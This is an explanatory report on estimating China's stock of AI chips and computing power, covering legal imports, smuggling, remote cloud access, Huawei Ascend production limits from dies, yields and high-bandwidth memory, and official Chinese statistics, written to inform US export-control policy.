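# Estimating China's AI chips and computing power for US export-control policy

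## What is counted, in what unit, and how the total is added up

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and the best-known designer is the American firm Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricts the memory used in these chips and the machines used to make them. These restrictions are meant to limit how much compute Chinese developers can get, so judging the policy requires some idea of how much they already have. Published estimates for roughly the same date range from about 1 million to nearly 3 million times the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2022.

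Outsiders have to estimate China's AI chips and computing power because those who know the figures do not publish them. Smugglers publish no records, and cloud companies do not disclose who their customers are. When the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, none would say. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note charts Chinese AI systems but treats the numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. China's government does announce a national total, but that figure has its own problems.

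### The rules behind the numbers

A few rule changes determine whether a given chip in China was imported legally or smuggled. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which had been on sale since 2020. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. BIS restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has unusually fast memory.

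In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most leading AI chips need, so stockpiles from before that date matter a great deal to any estimate of Chinese production. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20. Washington relented in July, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China then restricted H20 imports itself. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks chips, data centres and models, and it produces much of the data in this field. Because the rules changed over time, an H800 that reached Shenzhen in mid-2023 counts as a legal import, while one that arrived a year later counts as smuggled.

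### Dies, packages and H100-equivalents

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a finished package, as Epoch AI explains in its account of Huawei's prospects. A package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one large logic die and its 910C uses two, so a million Ascend logic dies could make a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs. Unit counts normally refer to packages.

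It is also easy to confuse a stock, which is everything held at a date, with a flow, which is what arrives in a period. A national total is a stock, whereas the 800,000 or so Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025 are a flow.

Packages differ too much in power for a plain count to mean anything, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. The convention in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is:

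H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means "dense" 8-bit operations per second, which are operations on numbers stored in eight bits, measured without skipping zeros. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. An H20 is about 0.15 H100e and an Ascend 910C is about 0.77, so one 910C counts as about five H20s.

That ratio arguably understates the H20's usefulness for serving a model to users (inference). Inference often leaves the arithmetic units sitting idle until data arrives from memory, and the H20's memory is fast enough to make it arguably better than an H100 for this work. The Ascend's ratio probably overstates its usefulness. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance,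 and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

The unit also leaves out the links between chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with the best concentrated in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly weak and scattered. The article argues that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, because weak chips must exchange data more often and spend more time waiting for one another. It also points out that an 8-bit measure doesn't count newer chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic. The distortion may be growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year on a measure that also includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit compute rose 2.6-fold.

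### Adding up the four sources

Compute can reach a Chinese developer in four ways, which gives an identity:

compute available to China = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + remote access

Remote access means using chips in data centres outside China over the internet. The most complete public attempt to estimate all four terms is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026.

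| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | an earlier estimate for 2024, a simulation for 2025 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | company reports, estimates for Huawei |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | simulation |
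| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the most reliable entry, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and their filings leave limited room for error. H20s make up about 1.5 million of the nearly 2 million legally imported chips but less than half of their compute. The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide and an analyst has to guess China's share. Zakaria counts AMD's MI308X at 0.66 H100e, more than four times an H20. That looks too high, because AMD designed the chip for the same market under the same rules. Valuing it like an H20 would lower the total by only about 17,000 H100e.

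A policy change could alter this line far more than any such correction. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. Since an H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, full use of the rule would more than triple the legal line. ChinaTalk left the pending orders out because nobody had confirmed them.

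Zakaria argues that the estimate for domestic chips is more accurate than those for smuggling or remote access because it draws on company reports. This holds for smaller makers such as Cambricon and Moore Threads. But Huawei, a private company, accounts for about 78% of the domestic total, and the figures for its output, 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, are themselves Epoch AI estimates. The conversion factors for Chinese chips add further doubt.

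The smuggling line adds estimates for 2024 and 2025. For 2024 it uses a median of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and counts each as one H100e. For 2025 it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, adds up the result and repeats this 200,000 times to produce a range of outcomes. The 2025 median was 240,000 until prosecutors alleged that people at the server maker Supermicro had diverted about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Zakaria then raised the lower bound to match, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

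Remote access, which is generally legal, is the largest entry and the least certain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gives the Chinese internet company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. At ChinaTalk's rate of 2.5 H100e per B200, the deal provides 37,500 H100e, and it would take 27 such deals to reach the median estimate. Zakaria built the simulation from ranges for individual projects, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The ranges for other sites came from tender documents and press reports. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects, but its correct size can't be determined from any document.

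King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, finds that the public record allows a wide range of estimates. Reported deals put the floor at 670,000 H100e. For the ceiling, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then subtracts chips that went to China or to firms without a cloud business and the compute that the leading American AI labs use. That leaves about 9 million H100e that someone could in principle rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the floor if press reports are accurate. Replacing Zakaria's median with the floor gives a national total of about 2.5 million H100e, while using the ceiling gives nearly 11 million.

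Chinese companies seem able to use this pool for large training runs, although Zakaria suggests that delays over long distances probably prevent it. Training needs fast links among the chips inside a data centre, but the engineers can work from anywhere. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Excluding remote access lowers the total from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, a bigger change than any likely correction to the filings or the Huawei conversion factors would make. The larger figure measures what Chinese labs can train with today, and the smaller measures what China would keep if foreign clouds cut off access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses a still narrower definition and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025,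 or a little over 1 million H100e. That count leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker it covers. ChinaTalk's figure for the same categories, legal imports plus Huawei, is about 1.16 million. The two figures are close because ChinaTalk took those numbers from Epoch AI.

The interval around the 2.8 million also needs correcting. Its ends, 1.8 and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be a true 90% interval only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range may still reflect the uncertainty better, given how much of the estimate rests on judgement.

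The tally adds up chips sold, with no deduction for chips that have burned out, and some of the A100s date from 2020. It also includes chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and that installation can take another few weeks or months. Smuggled hardware has the added problem that Nvidia will not service it.

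### A second estimate, from demand

Nick Corvino's companion piece to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute China's AI services must be using, without using shipment data. Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after both had finished.

Corvino first estimates that inference keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Business use is the largest item, at about 50,000, based on his estimate of American business demand, partly from OpenAI's disclosures, and an assumption that China's is 40% as large. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 in total. His estimate for surveillance, military and industrial systems is 45,000, the number he trusts least. Chips that serve users are never fully busy, so he divides the 237,000 by an assumed utilisation of 55%, which gives 431,000 H100 equivalents.

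Corvino estimates training separately. He starts with the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raises them by half for likely under-reporting, and builds up a national budget of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the budget requires 128,000 chips. Inference and training together come to about 558,000 H100e, which he treats as the minimum China could have.

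In the last step, Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or idle between runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives the headline figure of 2.8 million. Assuming 30% gives 1.9 million, and assuming 10% gives 5.6 million.

So four-fifths of the total comes from one assumption, for which Corvino cites conversations and the range that others commonly propose. The step may also count idleness twice, because the 558,000 was already divided by 55% to include chips that sit idle part of the time. If 20% is the share of chips at work at any moment, the number to divide is the compute in use, which is 237,000 for inference plus, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. That gives roughly 1.4 million. The 2.8 million figure holds if the 20% means chips assigned to any job at all, but then four in five have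 no job, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese firms smuggling some chips and renting others abroad. Some capacity does sit idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025), from a Chinese state research academy, describes wide differences in how heavily AI computing centres are used, and singles out those that local governments and state-owned platforms built, but this falls well short of showing that 80% of capacity is idle.

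The agreement between the two ChinaTalk totals is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million in particular. Corvino acknowledges that both may be wrong, with errors that happen to cancel. His work does make a total far below half a million hard to believe. ChinaTalk claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

### The official Chinese figure

In a speech published in March 2026, the head of China's National Data Administration put the country's "intelligent computing power" at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. The number of chips this represents depends on the precision, meaning how many bits each number in the arithmetic takes up, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense operations a second at 8 bits, 989 trillion at 16 bits and, outside its specialised AI circuits,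 67 trillion at 32 bits. The official total would equal about 800,000 H100s at 8 bits, 1.6 million at 16 bits, or nearly 24 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure is more than Epoch AI's count for the entire world.

Some accounts, including CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), give the figure without stating its numerical precision. The full official report, released in June 2026, uses 16-bit precision, according to Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). The figure therefore converts to 1.6 million H100e, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. However, manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which are twice the dense speeds because they assume that the chip can skip zeros. If Chinese officials added up sparse speeds, the true figure is lower.

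Earlier announcements show how much a total can change when the numerical precision behind it changes without notice. Official statistics put AI computing at 90 exaflops (90,000 petaflops) at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). That was part of a national total of 280 exaflops, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives at 32 bits. The Digital China Summit (2025) puts AI computing at 748 exaflops for the first quarter of 2025. China did not install seven times its existing AI hardware in three months, so most of the increase must come from counting operations on numbers with fewer bits.

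The next increase is harder to explain. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) put the official total at 780,000 petaflops in late August 2025, and the total had doubled by the end of the year. The increase equals about 820,000 H100s, while Huawei's whole production for 2025 would come to little more than 600,000 H100e even if every unit had been a 910C. Wider coverage in the official count is a likely reason. According to Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025), the state's own monitoring platform could monitor only 857,000 petaflops in December 2025, so nearly half of the official total was unmonitored. The official total's agreement with ChinaTalk's in-country figure is encouraging, but the method behind ChinaTalk's figure is largely unknown.

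### Single sites and newer totals

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't rely on sales data or official statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile covers one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts date the start of each building's operation from signs such as turning fans on the cooling towers, infer electrical power from the cooling equipment, and estimate compute from the chips that Huawei probably installed. They put the site at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts this at 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100e, roughly two-thirds of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China a few months earlier.

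A national total of 1.8 million H100e would fill 22 sites of Horinger's present size, though one site cannot confirm that total. At the end of 2025, Horinger had only 19,000 H100e. China's official report counts 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips. If each held exactly 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, together they would hold about 320,000 H100e. Either many of the clusters have many more than 10,000 chips, or most of China's stock sits in small installations, where it is of little use for training the largest models.

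Newer totals are higher, though none of them repeats ChinaTalk's full sum. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the industry ministry's figure for the end of March 2026, and an aggregator's summary, Daily News' *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, gives an official 16-bit figure for July. These convert to about 1.9 million and 2.5 million H100e. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. Its April figure for China was 5%, but that figure counted compute by owner and excluded smuggled chips, so much of the apparent doubling probably comes from the change in what Epoch AI counted.

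## Estimating Huawei's Ascend output from dies, yields and memory

Because Huawei does not publish how many Ascends it produces, analysts work out how many it could produce from the parts it can get. Each chip needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line that joins them, so the scarcest of the three sets the limit:

finished chips = smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity) × packaging yield

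A 910C takes two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If Huawei had 3 million good dies but only 4 million stacks, it would have enough memory to assemble 500,000 910Cs, with 2 million dies left over. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging, 375,000 would remain.

Packaging capacity gets less attention than dies or memory. China has assembled chips for foreign companies for decades, and Epoch AI assumes memory will remain the tightest limit through 2028. Its forecasts would be too high if dies or packaging ran short first.

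### From wafers to good dies

The supply of dies is itself a product of four numbers:

good dies per month = wafers started per month × share allotted to Ascend × dies per wafer × yield

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's domestically produced dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that about 80 of Huawei's 665 mm² dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. One of its sources said that about 16 of the 80 worked fully, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times had reported a 40% yield in February 2025, but CSIS's industry sources called that figure incorrect. The newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance.

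Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, then

yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. It assumes a yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. It calculates that an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12% at the same defect density.

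| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Very large AI die | 800 mm² | 12% |

All the figures in the table depend on the assumed 70% yield for Huawei's phone processors, and small changes to that assumption alter them considerably. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on those processors between 50% and 70%. At 70%, the 910C's die would yield 18%, close to the 20% that CSIS heard from its source, but at 50% it would yield only about 3%. A 40% yield on the Ascend die would imply about 83% on the phone chip, well above the reported range. This favours 20% over 40% for early 2025, though yields usually improve as a factory gains experience.

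The formula also counts too many dies as lost, since a defect does not always ruin a die. Designers include spare circuits, and a manufacturer can switch off a faulty part and sell the chip as a slower model. Nvidia does this routinely, but Huawei has found less demand for its degraded chips, according to CSIS.

The wafer supply has grown quickly. CSIS put SMIC's output at 20,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, and its sources expected 50,000 by the end of 2025. SMIC had been short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, and got them from other Chinese companies that had stockpiled more than they used. If all 50,000 wafers went to Ascend, they would yield 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs. About 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year. SMIC won't allot all of these wafers to Ascend, because Huawei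 also needs chips for phones and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. It says that 20,000 of these wafers or fewer would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies per month. That monthly figure can't be right, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 3.8 million good dies a year, enough for 1.9 million 910Cs before packaging losses. This still supports the paper's main point, that SMIC no longer limits Ascend production.

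New capacity takes months to show up in sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a fresh wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. A wafer started after April 2026 would therefore not become a finished chip until 2027.

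### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's dies in 2024 and 2025 came from TSMC as well as SMIC. US rules barred TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei ordered them through intermediaries. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through a company called Sophgo. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies, while Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million.

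Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, also put the number of dies near 3 million in his March 2025 analysis of the 910C. This stock meant Huawei could build its new flagship in volume regardless of SMIC's yields. Three million dies would make 1.5 million 910Cs, or about 1.1 million after packaging losses at the rate CSIS reports. Two million dies would make 750,000 after the same rate of losses.

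Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The 2025 figure is about four times the 200,000 that a US official had given. The chips from both years contain at least 1.97 million working dies in total, and even the lower estimate of the TSMC stock would cover nearly all of them before packaging losses. A high Ascend count for those years is therefore poor evidence of what SMIC can produce. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

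Physical evidence supports this account. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies, an older type of HBM, and parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. A few samples are enough to show that Huawei used foreign parts, but not to estimate what share of its chips contain them.

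### The memory budget

Memory became the main constraint once SMIC expanded. Like the dies, most of it came from a stockpile. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks. About 7 million of them arrived in the month between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Press reports of the plan had given buyers months of warning. Other suppliers bring the total to about 13 million stacks.

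Epoch AI uses that total to work out how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026.

| Step | Memory (million GB) |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 166.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs (64 GB each) and 610,000 910Cs (128 GB each), with 20% lost in packaging | 121.6 |
| Left for 2026 | 44.8 |

The remaining 44.8 million GB would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would still work after packaging. This remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either change it a lot. No public document establishes what share of the stockpile Huawei got. If it got 70%, the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 working chips, and if it got 90%, about 410,000.

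Smuggled memory adds to Huawei's supply, and the evidence for it is weaker still. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly helped get restricted HBM into China. Patel and colleagues say this was done by supplying non-functional chips with HBM attached. Both distributors publish monthly revenue, so Epoch AI treats any revenue above their normal level as smuggling, converts it to memory at $15 per GB and assigns 80% to Huawei. By this estimate, using smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs, which raises the 2026 figure from 280,000 to 430,000.

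Epoch AI calls this highly speculative. Revenue can jump for legitimate reasons, and the assumed price may be too low. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that memory from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. The two analyses also disagree about whether the trade continued. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the distributors' revenues had returned to normal, though they allowed that others might be open. Epoch AI includes enough smuggled memory in 2026 for 80,000 chips.

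### How a redesign changed the forecast for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall sharply. They thought the foreign HBM would run out by the end of the year and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each, and they estimated 250,000 to 300,000 without smuggling. They calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million with unlimited memory. That figure is best read as a ceiling, since at a 20% yield it would take about 52,000 wafers a month, nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity.

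Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is 1.5 million units, at least five times as many. It divides them by the source of their memory.

| Chip | Units | Memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, non-HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

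In both forecasts, Chinese HBM supports about 250,000 chips. Half of the newer forecast's total comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR's memory holds as much data as the 910C's but delivers it half as fast.

Huawei limited the effect of the 950PR's slow memory by selling the chip specifically for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the whole prompt before it answers. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each byte it reads, so slow memory matters less than it does in decode, when the model writes the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights again and again. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which uses the same logic dies.

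Patel and colleagues had judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models and for serving them on a large scale. Demand for the 950PR has been stronger than that suggests. Tom's Hardware calls it the main chip that China's largest technology companies want to buy, and says its price has risen by about 20%. But those companies have few alternatives, so strong demand does not show that the chip performs well.

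The redesign eased the shortage of good dies as well. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² in place of the 910C's two 665 mm² dies. At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, a wafer yields about 14 good dies of the larger size, enough for seven 910Cs, or about 50 of the smaller size, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also identifies smaller dies combined with advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to offset the limits of SMIC's process.

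The Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C. It performs about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, while a 910C counts as 0.77 H100e. As a result, the number of Ascends rises by nearly 90% between 2025 and 2026, but their combined compute rises only from roughly 560,000 to 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times Huawei's number, with nearly seven times as much compute per chip on average. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, and only 6% even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range.

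Epoch AI notes that the estimate of 1.5 million chips matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate's 750,000 950PRs are also Huawei's reported target and were not calculated from memory supply. Huawei's earlier target for 2026 was lower. According to Particle.news, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company planned about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for that year. The newer estimate requires about 3 million dies, because every chip in it uses two.

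Revenue provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by 805,000 units gives an average price of about $9,300. At that price, $12 billion corresponds to 1.3 million chips. This figure is uncertain because Huawei may keep some chips for its own cloud and the mix of models has changed, but it makes a total of 300,000 very unlikely.

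### Chinese memory and the outlook to 2028

Once the stockpile runs out, production depends on how much HBM China makes or smuggles, unless Huawei builds more chips without HBM. Estimates of Chinese HBM production in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks, while the analyst Erich Grunewald used 7 million in a forecast of China's compute purchases. The lower estimate would supply 250,000 910Cs and the higher one 875,000, before packaging losses.

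Timing alone can produce a gap of that size. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects that number to reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each figure only at the end of the year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Those two assumptions cut Epoch AI's estimate of 2026 Ascend output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. Its estimate of 240,000 chips implies about 1.5 million Chinese stacks, each holding more than 16 GB. Together they hold about as much memory as the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected.

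Epoch AI then projects what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, plus everything from a much smaller maker, XMC. Huawei's projected output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's rises to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output stays at around 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

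The reason for the gap changes over those years. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 its lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in compute per gigabyte grows to about 9 times. More memory would help Huawei less by then, because its chips get much less compute from each gigabyte than Nvidia's. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, with Huawei's output from Chinese HBM reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

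Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's total, but the amount would have to be enormous to change the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per GB, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

Recent news suggests that China's HBM production is behind schedule. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a generation newer than most of the stockpile, and that large-scale production was planned for 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported in 2026 that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production. In late October, Popa relayed that CXMT would begin limited production of the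 next version, HBM3E, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output works. The figure for SK Hynix is about 70%. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that mass production is possible in 2027.

Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. That casts doubt on the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that were supposed to use Chinese HBM in 2026. Removing them all would lower the year's total to about 1.26 million units and 760,000 H100e. Some may still exist, because Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM from an unnamed supplier. The delay matters more for later years, when the forecast relies entirely on Chinese HBM.

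Huawei has brought forward its next chips, but launching them earlier does not increase the supply of memory. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960DT and the third for the 960PR. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up with demand.

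## Estimating how many banned chips are smuggled into China

The supply of memory and dies limits how many chips Huawei can make, but nothing comparable limits smuggling. Analysts therefore estimate smuggling from traders' advertisements for banned chips in China, criminal cases, and customs records that don't match. Each source covers only part of the trade, so every national estimate depends on a guess about the rest.

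A typical smuggler buys servers through a shell company in Southeast Asia, supposedly for local use, and ships them on to China under a false label. Analysts can count chips when the chips leave legitimate sales channels (diversion) or when traders sell them inside China (resale).

### The CNAS estimates for 2024

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald forecast that hundreds of banned chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Their simulations suggested that a concerted smuggling effort could bring in anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. If such an effort took place in 2024, they estimated a 50% chance that it would smuggle more than 12,500 chips.

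*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, June 2025) put the median for 2024 at 140,000 chips, about eleven times the earlier forecast. By then, journalists had found brokers in China who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. The higher estimate doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because nobody has measured the true number and 140,000 was within the range of the original simulation.

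Most of the 2025 estimate comes from a simple product:

chips per year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

The Wall Street Journal reported about 70 sellers advertising banned chips, 25 of whom its reporters verified, and the researchers found a similar number in their own searches. They assumed that the true number of sellers could be half or double that, and that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

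| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 38 | about 75 | 150 |
| Chips per vendor per year | 204 | about 1,560 | 12,000 |
| Total chips | 7,800 | about 118,000 | 1.8 million |

The middle column uses geometric means, which suit ranges this wide. Most of the spread in the total comes from sales volumes, for which the high estimate is 59 times the low one. The high estimate for the number of vendors is only four times the low one.

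The choice of sales range also raises the estimate a great deal. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the news reports imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year. They went higher because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations may have escaped notice. Later evidence partly supports the higher range. In mid-2025 the Financial Times traced more than $1 billion of smuggled chips over about three months, with a single seller, Gate of the Era, accounting for nearly $400 million. But journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, so the typical vendor may sell far less than the reports suggest.

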